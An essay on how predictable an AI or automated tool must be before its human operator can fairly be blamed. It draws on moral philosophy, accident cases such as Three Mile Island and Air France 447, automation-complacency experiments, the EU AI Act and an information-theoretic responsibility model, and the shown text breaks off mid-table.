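# How predictable an AI tool must be before its human operator can fairly be blamed

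## What makes blaming an operator fair

When a hospital's AI tool marks a scan as clear, a radiologist approves the result, and the patient turns out to have a tumour, is it fair to blame the radiologist? The same question comes up about people who supervise self-driving cars, lawyers who file a brief that a chatbot drafted, and engineers who let a software agent change a live system. All of them are operators, meaning people who use, supervise or approve the work of an AI tool or automated system at the time it acts. An operator is often the last person who could have stopped the harm and the easiest to find afterwards, but whether she deserves blame depends partly on how the tool behaves. Accident investigators faced the same problem decades ago in nuclear control rooms and airliner cockpits, and much of the vocabulary comes from there.

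### Control and knowledge

*The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) lays out the two conditions philosophers usually set on blame. The person must have had adequate control over what she did, and she must have been sufficiently aware of what she was doing and its possible consequences. For an operator, this means she must have been able to act otherwise in time and to foresee the harm.

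In the encyclopedia's example, John presses a wall button in a gym and starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on. She falls and breaks her arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he seems to have an excuse. He loses it if his ignorance was his own fault, for example because he threw away the instruction booklet he got when he was hired, or walked past a sign above the button that warned of the treadmill. Philosophers therefore usually state the knowledge condition in terms of what a person could reasonably have foreseen, which may be more than she actually foresaw.

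Philosophers dispute how much ignorance this excuses. Some, including Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen, hold that ignorance counts against someone only if it results from her knowingly doing wrong earlier, for instance by throwing away the manual while believing that she ought to read it. Few careless operators would be to blame on that view, and most philosophers think it excuses too many people. William FitzPatrick instead asks whether the person could reasonably have been expected to inform herself, given her abilities and opportunities, and failed to do so through a vice such as laziness or overconfidence. This test works better for judging operators, if only because much of it can be checked, including whether a manual described the failure and whether the employer gave the operator time to read it.

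Philosophers disagree about a harder question, which is how specific the foresight must be. Some think John must have been able to foresee a broken arm, while others think it is enough that he could foresee somebody getting hurt. The answer matters a great deal for AI tools, because nearly everyone who uses one knows that it sometimes makes mistakes. If that general knowledge were enough, nearly every operator would meet the knowledge condition, regardless of how predictable the tool was.

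Knowing in general that a tool sometimes fails does support some limited blame. Alexander Guerrero argues that a person who is unsure whether an act is permissible can be to blame for going ahead, because uncertainty about possible harm is a reason for restraint. An operator who knows only that her tool fails now and then has a reason to hesitate before relying on it at all, but no reason to stop at one scan rather than another. So when a tool is unpredictable, the decision to depend on it is open to criticism, rather than the failure to catch the error, and in many workplaces someone other than the operator made that decision.

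Unpredictability also weakens control. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias imagines a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm. Radio signals take twenty minutes to arrive, so she can't stop the vehicle before it falls into a hole, and nobody would hold her responsible. Had she known about the hole beforehand, she could have sent the command to stop twenty minutes earlier. An operator who can foresee an error has more time to prevent harm than one who learns of it only once the harm has begun. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that a human overseer can intervene only if she understands that something is wrong and has the means to change it. It warns that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to do it.

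### Four things the word "responsible" can mean

Arguments about operators often go wrong because "responsibility" has several meanings. Role responsibility consists of the duties that come with a job, such as a lawyer's duties to her client. Causal responsibility concerns what a person's conduct brought about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* distinguishes it from moral responsibility with the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion she had no reason to expect. She caused the explosion, but it may still be wrong to blame her for it. Legal responsibility is whatever a court or statute imposes on a person, such as a fine or a duty to pay damages.

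The radiologist may have all four kinds of responsibility or only some of them. Approving the scan was her job. If a second look would have caught the error, her approval let it through. A court might make her or the hospital pay. These facts don't settle whether she deserves blame, although people easily infer blame from her role ("it was her job to check"). American aviation law similarly makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the operation of the aircraft. That rule assigns a role, and courts have used it to assign liability, but it cannot establish that a particular pilot could have foreseen a particular failure.

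### Moral crumple zones

Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named what happens when people ignore these differences after an accident. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is the nearest human, who absorbs the blame for a system she had little control over. This protects the technology's reputation and damages hers. Elish based the idea on two accidents.

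On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania began to lose cooling water through a relief valve that had opened as designed and then jammed. An indicator light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators had no way to silence the trivial ones. Thinking that the system held too much water, they cut the emergency cooling flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, and part of the core melted. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) agreed that the accident would have stayed minor if the operators had left the cooling on, but denied that this was the fundamental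 cause. It found that their training was greatly deficient and their written procedures were confusing. It also found that the same kind of valve had stuck open in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant, whose reactor also came from Babcock & Wilcox, and that operators there had interfered with the cooling in the same way. In a memorandum written 13 months before Three Mile Island, a Babcock & Wilcox engineer urged the company to send plants clear instructions, but it did not send them.

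Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 while flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot could not work without that reading, so the aircraft handed control to the pilots and dropped its automatic protection against stalling. One of the two junior pilots in the cockpit pulled the nose up, although the remedy for a stall is to push it down. The nose went so high that the computer rejected the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. Neither control stick showed what the other pilot was doing. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze. French investigators listed several causes, including training and the way the system gave feedback,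 while the American press, as Elish shows, told it mostly as a story of pilot failure. Airbus already knew that the tubes could ice up and had started to replace them, but had not yet replaced the ones on this aircraft.

The French courts have since moved away from that story. In 2023 a lower court cleared Airbus and Air France. Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026) reports that the court accepted they had been imprudent in some respects but saw no indisputable causal link to the crash. On 21 May 2026 the Paris appeals court convicted both companies of corporate manslaughter and fined each €225,000, the maximum. DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026) reports that it held them "solely and entirely responsible". The prosecutors had concentrated on poor training and the failure to follow up earlier sensor faults, according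 to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026). Both companies said they would appeal to France's highest court. Nobody disputes that the pilots put the aircraft into the stall, yet the appeals court placed all the legal responsibility on the companies. The case therefore separates nearly all the meanings of "responsible", including physically causing an accident, being at fault and being legally liable.

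Three Mile Island supports Elish better than Flight 447 does. The operators at Three Mile Island had wrong information about the valve and no warning that this kind of failure misleads people, so the knowledge condition fails almost completely. Elish accepts that the pilots of Flight 447 should have had the knowledge and the time to recover from a stall that began at high altitude. She defends them on the grounds that the junior pilots had spent most of their careers watching automation fly, and manual skills fade without use. She adds that regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly so long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, which leaves the pilot as the only part that can officially fail. These are good reasons to reduce the pilots' blame, but weaker reasons to remove it.

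Not every automated system produces a crumple zone. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. The technicians could tell something had gone wrong only when patients complained of pain, and the software and its manufacturer were blamed. Elish suggests this was partly because months of inquiry had established the fault before the press took an interest. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, think that many companies now put operators in a crumple zone deliberately, or at least benefit from having them there. A firm that requires a human to approve each action of an AI agent gets both a legal defence and somebody to blame. They argue that this approval is meaningful only if the person knows why the agent proposes the action and whether it can be undone, has enough time to judge it, and can refuse it in a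 way the software cannot bypass. These requirements apply the knowledge and control conditions to the system's design.

### The responsibility gap

Elish writes about cases in which the wrong person is blamed. Matthias had earlier described harms for which there may be no one who can fairly be blamed. In his account, the manufacturer passes control to the operator by stating in the operating manual what the machine will do in normal use, and the operator can then answer for the results. A man who burns his house down with a candle is at fault, but if the candle explodes, the maker is at fault, because people don't ordinarily expect candles to explode.

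A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory upsets this division. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since installation, and neither could the building's staff. Because such a system learns by trial and error, it will make some errors even when everyone has done their work properly. Matthias calls it a responsibility gap when nobody has enough control over a machine's action to answer for it, and he considers it unjust to fill that gap by blaming whichever human is convenient.

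Matthias's argument has limits. He allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without advertising their dangers. His argument is also strongest for machines that keep changing while in use. If a tool stays fixed between updates, someone can test it beforehand and give the operator the results, which would partly replace the manual. The choice of results matters a good deal. Matthias remarks in a footnote that a statistic such as "97% of elevators operate within 1% of their optimal performance" is no useful answer to the question of responsibility. He is right about a bare average, because of what it leaves out.

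### Two readers with the same error rate

Engineers and vendors often call a tool "reliable" without saying which of several properties they mean. Accuracy is the share of cases the tool gets right. Consistency is how often it gives the same result when someone repeats a task under the same conditions. Predictability is how well an operator can tell beforehand which cases the tool will get wrong. Calibration is how closely the tool's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a tool is well calibrated, about 90 percent of the answers it gives with 90 percent confidence are correct.

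Suppose two AI image readers each examine 10,000 chest scans, of which 1,000 show a tumour. Each misses 50 tumours and raises no false alarms, so each is right 99.5 percent of the time and clears 9,050 scans. The first reader misses every tumour behind the collarbone and no others. The second reader's misses have no pattern that anyone can find. Suppose also that a radiologist has time either to re-read one in ten of the cleared scans or to check one small region in all of them, and that she spots any tumour in what she checks. With the first reader, she can check behind the collarbone on every cleared scan and find all 50 missed tumours. With the second, the best she can do is re-read a tenth of the cleared scans, and she should expect to find five.

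If the radiologist who works with the first reader misses a tumour behind the collarbone, it is reasonable to ask why she did not look there. The radiologist with the second reader can fairly be asked whether she did the re-reading her job required, but not why she failed to pick out the scan that the tool misread, since nothing distinguished it from the others. If she had to re-read every scan, the tool would save her no work, and people are poor at staying alert to a machine that is nearly always right.

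The second reader could give the same answer every time it sees a given scan and still miss tumours in no recognisable pattern. If anything, an inconsistent version would be easier to handle, because the radiologist could run each scan twice and look closely wherever the answers differed. Calibration can help if the reader's confidence is lower for the scans it gets wrong. A reader that attached 99.4 percent confidence to every scan it cleared would be almost perfectly calibrated here, since 9,000 of the 9,050 are clear, but the radiologist would not learn which scans to check.

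The first reader, too, can fairly be blamed only if somebody has found the blind spot and told her about it. A failure can be predictable to some people and not to others. At Three Mile Island, the supplier and the regulator both had the Davis-Besse incident in their files, so the operators' mistake was foreseeable to them, but nobody had told the operators. Blame for a predictable failure belongs first to whoever knew of it and kept it from the operator, and it passes to the operator once she has the warning and the means to act on it.

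An operator can be warned about a tool's errors and still lack the means to catch them. One of Matthias's examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer from biopsy images, whose designers accepted more false alarms to make missed cancers very unlikely. A doctor who knew this would know to double-check the positive results. But the designers meant the program for remote areas, where there is no experienced pathologist to check them.

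### Liability without blame

Many lawyers and some philosophers would say that the purpose of legal liability is to discourage carelessness, or to keep victims from bearing their losses alone, rather than to give people what they deserve. On either view, it might be right to hold an operator liable even if they deserve little or no blame.

Respected philosophers have defended deterrence as a basis for holding people responsible. Moritz Schlick held in 1930 that to ask who is responsible is only to ask where punishment or reward will be effective. J. J. C. Smart argued in 1961 that holding someone responsible means believing she would have refrained if she had been given a motive. The standard objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also records, is that such a theory could justify treating people as guilty when everyone knows they are innocent. R. Jay Wallace adds that it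 leaves out the attitude central to blame, which concerns what the person has already done.

Justifying blame as a deterrent still requires some evidence about the tool. No penalty could have led the second radiologist to pick out the right scan, but a penalty can change her broader conduct, such as how many scans she re-reads and whether she agrees to use the reader at all. A lawmaker who wants to deter therefore has to show that more care by operators would reduce the harm, which is a weaker claim than that this operator could have foreseen this error. The lawmaker should also consider who else could take care. If radiologists are penalised for every missed tumour, the company that built the reader has less reason to look for blind spots.

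The case for compensating a victim does not depend on whether the error was predictable, because the loss is the same either way. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian case that Medsker and Virmani discuss, a chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal held the airline liable for whatever appears on its website and awarded the customer C$812, without requiring him to identify an employee who should have caught the mistake. Matthias notes that societies already spread the cost of faultless accidents through insurance and taxation. These arrangements pay victims more reliably than a radiologist or control-room technician could out of her own pocket, so the need for compensation is seldom, by itself, a reason to hold the operator responsible.

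## Experiments on how well people monitor reliable machines

It is fair to blame somebody for failing to watch a machine only if an ordinary careful person could have watched it well enough. Investigators have often assumed that such a person could. NASA's 1976 coding manual for aviation incident reports had a category for "complacency", defined as self-satisfaction that leads to poor vigilance because of an "unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". A complacent pilot is at fault by definition, since the assumption is unjustified, but the definition gives no way to work out how much watching would have been enough. Since the early 1990s, psychologists have tried to measure how well people watch machines and under what conditions they stop.

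### Machines that fail at a steady rate

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports on 40 people who used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. An earlier report for the US Navy, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), described the main experiment, which had 24 adults. Each participant did three jobs at once: keeping a target in the centre of a window with a joystick, pumping fuel between tanks to hold two of them at the right level, and supervising an automated system that checked four dials for faults.

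Sixteen faults occurred in every ten-minute block. In each, a pointer moved away from the middle of its dial. Normally the automation detected the fault, turned on a red warning light and corrected the pointer within four seconds. When it failed to detect one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to spot the pointer and press a key. The researchers varied the automation's reliability, defined as the percentage of faults it detected. In one group, reliability stayed constant, at 87.5 percent (14 of 16 faults) for half the participants and 56.25 percent (9 of 16) for the other half. In the other group, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes.

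The groups did not differ significantly in the first block. In each of the next eleven blocks, people with varying automation caught significantly more of the faults that the automation missed. Their detection rate passed 80 percent after the fourth block, while the rate for people with constant automation stayed low. The researchers switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, and the constant group improved but never caught up. Both groups did equally well on the joystick and fuel tasks, so the variable group did not gain its advantage by neglecting its other work.

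More surprisingly, the reliability of the constant automation made no significant difference. People whose machine missed seven faults in every block were no better at catching them than people whose machine missed two. Parasuraman and colleagues offer no explanation for this. They had predicted the gap between constant and varying automation, based on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment", a fixed view that a person forms when she first meets a device and keeps for as long as it seems to behave the same way. The set-up may have helped to preserve that view, because when a participant missed a fault, the pointer went back by itself after ten seconds, so she could miss many without finding out.

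The researchers told both groups that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed, but also told them to focus on the joystick and the fuel. Plenty of employers likewise tell people to watch for a machine's errors while concentrating on other work. The result suggests that a general warning is not enough to keep people looking when the machine behaves steadily and they have a good reason to look elsewhere. "Complacency" is also a doubtful word for what happened, because the participants were partly doing as they were told.

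When watching the dials was the only task, people caught the faults very efficiently, and it no longer mattered whether the automation's reliability was constant. So they were able to see the faults, but missed them when other work took their attention away. Whoever decided how many tasks the operator should do at once therefore shares the blame for what she misses, unless she took on the second task herself, as some drivers of partly automated cars do.

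An employer can also improve monitoring. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, found that people monitored automation better when control of a task moved back and forth between them and the machine. Such switching may harm performance little. In another experiment in the 1992 report, people alternated between ten minutes of manual work and ten minutes with one task automated, and they showed no lasting loss of performance when they took the task back. That experiment lasted only hours, however, so it is weak evidence about pilots who have let an autopilot fly for most of their careers.

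### A single failure

The automation in those experiments missed at least two faults every ten minutes, far more than most people would accept from a tool they use at work. Molloy and Parasuraman therefore tested automation that failed only once, in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996). Among people with a simple monitoring task, and among those with a complex one along with other work, more caught the failure when it came in the first 10 minutes of a 30-minute session than when it came in the last 10. People who did only the complex monitoring task caught it equally well early and late. Perhaps people lose interest in a simple task and can't give monitoring enough attention when they have several tasks, although the experiment cannot show that these were the causes.

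This result makes it hard to justify judging operators by outcomes, because they don't choose when the machine fails, and someone who would have caught a failure in the fifth minute may miss the same failure in the twenty-fifth. Half an hour is short compared with a working shift. If attention fades this quickly in ordinary people who know they are being tested, an employer who relies on one person to watch for hours has planned badly, and an operator's failure to notice a fault late in the shift is weak evidence of carelessness.

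### Misses and false alarms

The kind of error matters as well as the number. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) separates incorrect advice from missing advice. People who follow incorrect advice show automation bias, while people who fail to notice a problem the tool missed show complacency. Other writers use "automation bias" for both. An operator can guard against incorrect advice by questioning it, but to guard against missing advice she has to keep looking for problems when the tool reports none, which is much more work.

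In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007), Wickens and Colcombe gave student pilots a tracking task similar to steering an aircraft, along with an alert system that warned them of other aircraft on a collision course. In the first experiment, the basic version of the system had 10 misses and 10 false alarms among 80 aircraft. A more sensitive version, used in the second, had 4 misses and 16 false alarms, so both versions were right 75 percent of the time. With the more sensitive version, the pilots were less ready to act on an alert, but they judged collisions more accurately and did better at the tracking task. They could rely more on the system when it was silent, which left them free to concentrate on the tracking task.

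A figure of 75 percent would have hidden all of these differences, which matter when assigning blame. Pilots who have heard many false alarms respond more slowly to the next alarm, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. In some air traffic control systems, well over half of the alarms may be false. If a controller using one of these systems is slow to act on a true alarm, part of the explanation lies with whoever set the alert's sensitivity. That person may have had good reasons, since a less sensitive alert would miss more collisions.

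### What the 0.70 figure measures

In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon reviewed 20 studies of imperfect diagnostic aids and extracted 35 data points, each relating an aid's reliability to how people performed with it compared with working alone. The trend across these points showed that people on average did worse with an aid than without it when its reliability was below about 0.70. That threshold seems like it could serve as a standard for operators.

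The 0.70 figure is an average over laboratory tasks, so it is a poor basis for a court or an employer to decide whether relying on a particular tool was reasonable or careless. The level at which an aid begins to help must depend on how good the person is without it. Advice that is right 80 percent of the time will help a novice who is right 60 percent of the time, but may only distract an expert who is right 95 percent of the time. A worthless tool can also have high accuracy. If 1,000 of 10,000 chest scans show a tumour, a program that clears every scan has an accuracy of 0.90 even though it misses every tumour.

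The crossover also helps to decide whether anyone should provide the aid at all. In most workplaces a manager makes that decision, and people usually blame operators for a different one. If a hospital buys a tool with an accuracy of 0.60 and its staff then do worse than before, that figure counts against the hospital. High accuracy also doesn't show that a particular error was foreseeable.

Summarising earlier work, Wickens and Colcombe say that people may keep depending on an aid whose reliability has fallen below about 0.75, even when they would do better to ignore it. Operators are not excused just because this mistake is common, but a manager who hands out a poor tool cannot count on staff to correct for it.

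How much of the job the machine does also matters. Across 18 experiments, more automation generally went with better performance while the machine worked (an average rank correlation of 0.51, on a scale from −1 to 1) and worse performance when it broke down and people had to take over (−0.34). In experiments that compared machines that only present information with machines that choose what to do, the correlation for breakdowns was −0.90, but that figure comes from only two experiments. Whether people had few or many other tasks made no visible difference, which seems to conflict with the 1993 finding. However, only nine of the experiments measured performance during breakdowns, so a real difference could easily have gone unnoticed.

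The human-factors researchers Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that data from these experiments can predict performance in a complex workplace. In their view, complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and their behaviour is essentially unpredictable. If they are right, nobody should apply detection rates from students using a joystick to control-room operators. The experiments still undermine the assumption that a person who misses a failure must have been unusually careless, since ordinary volunteers miss many failures under quite mild conditions.

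### Whether users can learn where a tool errs

An operator can allow for a blind spot like the one behind the collarbone only after somebody has discovered it. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested whether users can discover such blind spots themselves. Each version of the experiment had 25 workers, hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each worker decided whether objects on an imaginary assembly line were defective, with advice from an AI system called Marvin. Accepting the advice earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. Workers could instead press a button that found the correct answer but earned nothing. They had no way to judge the objects on their own, so they could make money only by learning when Marvin went wrong.

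In the simplest versions, Marvin was wrong about every object of a certain kind, such as small circles, and right about everything else. Workers learned such rules slowly, from experience. One worker first decided that Marvin failed on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and needed about 45 rounds to work out that colour was irrelevant. Workers earned less when the rule had two parts, such as red squares and small circles, and generally also when the objects had more visible features.

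Workers had more trouble when Marvin's errors were partly random. When it was wrong on 70 or 85 percent of the objects that fitted the rule and never on the others, the share of workers who chose well still rose towards 100 percent. When it was wrong on 85 percent of the objects that fitted and 15 percent of the others, the share stayed close to 50 percent.

The payments may explain part of that last result. Accepting Marvin's advice outside the rule earns 4 cents if Marvin is never wrong there, but only 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent on average if it is wrong 15 percent of the time, so a worker who stopped accepting its advice lost very little. The researchers also removed the worst-performing quarter of workers, to exclude people who were not trying. Removing them probably makes learning look somewhat easier than it is.

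Even so, the experiment gives some reason to expect more of an experienced operator. If a tool has made the same simple mistake many times and she has seen the results, it is reasonable to ask why she did not notice. That question is much less reasonable when the errors are scattered. But the workers learned after every round whether they had chosen well, whereas a radiologist may not find out about a missed tumour for a year, if ever. An operator who gets no feedback has no practical way to learn even a simple pattern, however long she uses the tool.

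An update can also make what users have learned about a model out of date. *Beyond Accuracy* summarises earlier work in which Bansal and colleagues found that a more accurate version of a model can make the team of person and AI perform worse. This happens when the new version makes mistakes in cases where the old one was right and the user has learned to trust the model. They call an update more "backward compatible" the more of the old version's correct answers it keeps.

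Suppose an update to the collarbone reader cuts its misses from 50 in 10,000 scans to 20, raising its accuracy from 99.5 to 99.8 percent, but the misses are now all behind the heart instead of the collarbone. If nobody tells the radiologist, she will keep checking behind the collarbone, and the number of tumours that both she and the tool miss will rise from zero to 20. It would be unfair to blame her for these, because the maker could have found the change by running both versions on the same scans.

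Little evidence yet shows how far these findings hold for current AI tools. *Navigating AI Errors* (July 2026) compares different patterns of AI error because little earlier research had done so. Bansal's workers dealt with coloured shapes that had a handful of features. A paragraph from a chatbot has many more, and if more features make errors harder to learn, a chatbot's errors should be harder to learn than those in Bansal's experiment. However, this is an inference from a game, and people may do better with subjects they know well.

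### Fewer errors, each harder to catch

When a tool becomes more reliable, its operator can become more likely to miss each remaining error. In a hypothetical example, an older tool is wrong 10 percent of the time, and its operator misses 20 percent of its errors. A newer tool is wrong 1 percent of the time, and because it fails so rarely, its operator misses 70 percent of its errors.

| | Older tool | Newer tool |
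|---|---|---|
| Errors in 10,000 cases | 1,000 | 100 |
| Errors the operator catches | 800 | 30 |
| Errors that get through | 200 | 70 |
| Chance that an error gets through | 20% | 70% |

The newer tool reduces harm to the people it affects by 65 percent, and would halve it even if the operator caught no errors. But an investigator who looks only at the operator will find that she now misses 70 percent of errors, up from 20 percent, and may conclude that she has become careless.

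It is realistic to expect people to check a machine less as it becomes more reliable. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) combined earlier experiments in which people could either accept an automated recommendation or look at further information first. People checked less as the automation's alarms and all-clears became more trustworthy. The drop was steeper for all-clears (a regression slope of −0.90) than for alarms (−0.52), though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. In the 1992 result, by contrast, the level of reliability did not matter. Feedback may explain why the results differ, since people in Schuler's own experiments adjusted to the automation by seeing how each trial turned out.

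The fall from 80 to 30 percent might be sensible or dangerous, depending on the stakes. It is complacency only if the operator is checking less than she *should*. Suppose she checks cases at random and finds any error in a case she checks. With the older tool she has to check 10 cases to find one error, and with the newer tool 100. If catching an error is worth the time and effort of 50 checks, she should check every case from the older tool and none from the newer one. If an error may kill somebody, checking everything might be worthwhile with both. Schuler's participants seem to have made a similar trade, accepting some loss of accuracy in detecting threats so that they could give more attention to a second task.

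In most organisations the operator does not decide how much checking is enough. If her employer expects her to check every case and gives her the time, but she approves most of them unread, she can be blamed for neglecting her job. If her employer has cut the time for checking because the tool is now so good, the employer has in effect chosen to let some errors through. The 70 people harmed may have a claim against somebody, but it would be wrong to treat each error as the operator's personal failure.

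The operator would also need a long time to notice a pattern in so few errors. If she handles 20 cases a day, the newer tool makes an error about once a week, and she catches one roughly every 17 working days. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from "systemic" oversight, in which people such as developers look at how a tool performs across many cases. As tools improve, finding patterns in the errors increasingly falls to the people doing systemic oversight, and so does the responsibility for warning the operator about them.

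### Automation bias in the EU's AI Act

The European Union has written a term from this psychological research, "automation bias", into its main law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act. Article 14 of the Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Among other things, the people overseeing them must be able to remain aware of automation bias, defined as their tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

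These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to postpone them. The National Law Review reports that the amendment came into force on 27 July. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery.

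In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier criticise the provision. The Act splits responsibility for oversight between the provider, who develops the system, and the deployer, who uses it, and they argue that this split does not match the causes of automation bias. The experiments support their argument. In the 1993 study, people missed failures only when the automation's reliability was steady and they also had other work to do. A provider has some influence over the first condition and a deployer over the second, so each could truthfully say that its own contribution would have been harmless without the other's.

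They also think a breach would be hard to prove. To show that an overseer was biased, somebody has to show that the system's output was wrong and that she should have seen it, and for many decisions nobody can establish the correct answer. It is much harder to say whether a company should have hired a particular applicant than whether a pointer has left the middle of a dial. For decisions like hiring, a regulator may have to test overseers on cases with known answers, much as the psychologists did.

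Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards under the Act should refer to the latest research on automation bias and on how people work with AI. That would help, because awareness alone looks like a weak remedy. In the 1992 experiment, the people with constant automation had heard that it was not completely reliable, but their detection rate stayed low. Knowing about their own bias may help operators more than knowing about the machine's faults, but it does not give them more time. Without stricter standards, a deployer could train its staff about automation bias, leave their workload unchanged, and later cite the training as proof that the operator should have known better.

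## Calculating how much of a decision belongs to the operator

An operator who approves whatever a machine recommends formally has the final say, but anyone who can see the machine's output can predict each of her decisions. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018; journal version 2020) builds a formula on this observation. The formula expresses causal responsibility, or how much the operator's own contribution changed the outcome, as a share between 0 and 1. If that share were a good guide to blame, a court could calculate who was really making the decisions.

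### The formula

The model uses entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 99 times in 100 has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, because it is easy to guess the result. If each outcome x has the probability p(x), the entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Let X be the operator's choice and Y the machine's classification. H(X) is then the uncertainty of somebody who knows only how often the operator makes each choice. H(X|Y), the conditional entropy, is the uncertainty that remains once this person also knows what the machine recommended. The operator's share is the ratio of the two:

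Resp(X) = H(X|Y) / H(X) = [H(X,Y) − H(Y)] / H(X)

Here H(X,Y) is the joint entropy of the two variables. The operator's share is 1 if she ignores the machine, because its output then does not help predict what she does, and 0 if the output fully determines what she does.

Suppose the machine answers yes half the time, and the operator disagrees with it in 20 percent of cases, equally often when it says yes and when it says no. She also answers yes half the time, so H(X) and H(Y) are both 1 bit. The four combinations of answers have probabilities of 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, so the joint entropy is 1.72 bits. Her share of the decision is (1.72 − 1) / 1 = 0.72. It falls to 0.29 if she disagrees in 5 percent of cases, and to 0.08 if she disagrees in 1 percent.

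The operator with a share of 0.72 agreed with the machine in 80 percent of decisions, so the share is not the percentage of decisions she made herself. The share also depends on how often the machine outputs "yes". If it does so in only 2 percent of cases, and she still departs from 1 percent of its "yes" outputs and 1 percent of its "no" outputs, her share is 0.42 instead of 0.08. Nearly all her choices are then "no", so there is little uncertainty about them to begin with, and her few departures account for much of it. An operator who always did the opposite of what the machine recommended would have a share of zero, because her choices would be perfectly predictable from its recommendations.

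### Better machines leave a smaller share

Douer and Meyer also calculate what the share should be for a rational operator who knows the machine's error rates and makes the best use of both its output and her own observations. They describe the operator's and the machine's abilities by detection sensitivity, or d′, which is the distance between the average reading for a real target and the average reading for a harmless object, measured in standard deviations. A person or machine with a d′ of zero cannot tell the two apart. With a neutral threshold, a d′ of 1 means being right 69 percent of the time, and a d′ of 2.3 means 87 percent.

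The operator's share of a decision rises with her own ability and falls as the machine's ability rises. In the calculated examples, it drops below 20 percent when the machine's d′, a measure of how well it tells targets from harmless objects, is more than double hers, and is close to zero when it is more than triple. If the two are equally able, her share is 40 to 60 percent when both are good and 60 to 80 percent when both are poor, because a poor machine gives her little reason to change her mind. These figures assume that she and the machine's designers agree on how bad each kind of error is. If they disagree strongly, she should rely on the machine less, even if its d′ is much higher than hers.

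An operator may have the authority to overrule every recommendation and still contribute almost nothing to the decisions, because the machine is better than she is. With autonomous weapons in mind, Douer and Meyer conclude that merely requiring a human in the loop can be futile.

The model gives the same share to an operator who must approve each action and to one who can only stop it, because it leaves out time and attention. This omission is serious because people in the monitoring experiments missed many failures that they could easily see when they had nothing else to do. An operator who lets an action go ahead may have judged it correct or may not have noticed it.

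### Two laboratory tests

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the predictions on 60 students who played quality inspectors in a factory. Each item appeared as a rectangle, and defective items were taller on average, though the heights overlapped. A red or green square showed how an automated system had classified the item. Students earned one point for a correct decision, lost one for rejecting a good item, and lost two for accepting a defective one. The experimenters varied the overlap so that half the students had a d′ of 1 and the other half had a d′ of 2.3. Every student judged 100 items with a weaker system and 100 with a better one, and learned after each item whether the decision was right. The first 50 items with each system were mainly for practice.

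The students also rated their own contribution from 1 to 7 on three questions, such as whether they had relied more on the system than on themselves.

| Students' d′ | System's d′ | Predicted share | Measured share | Felt contribution (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

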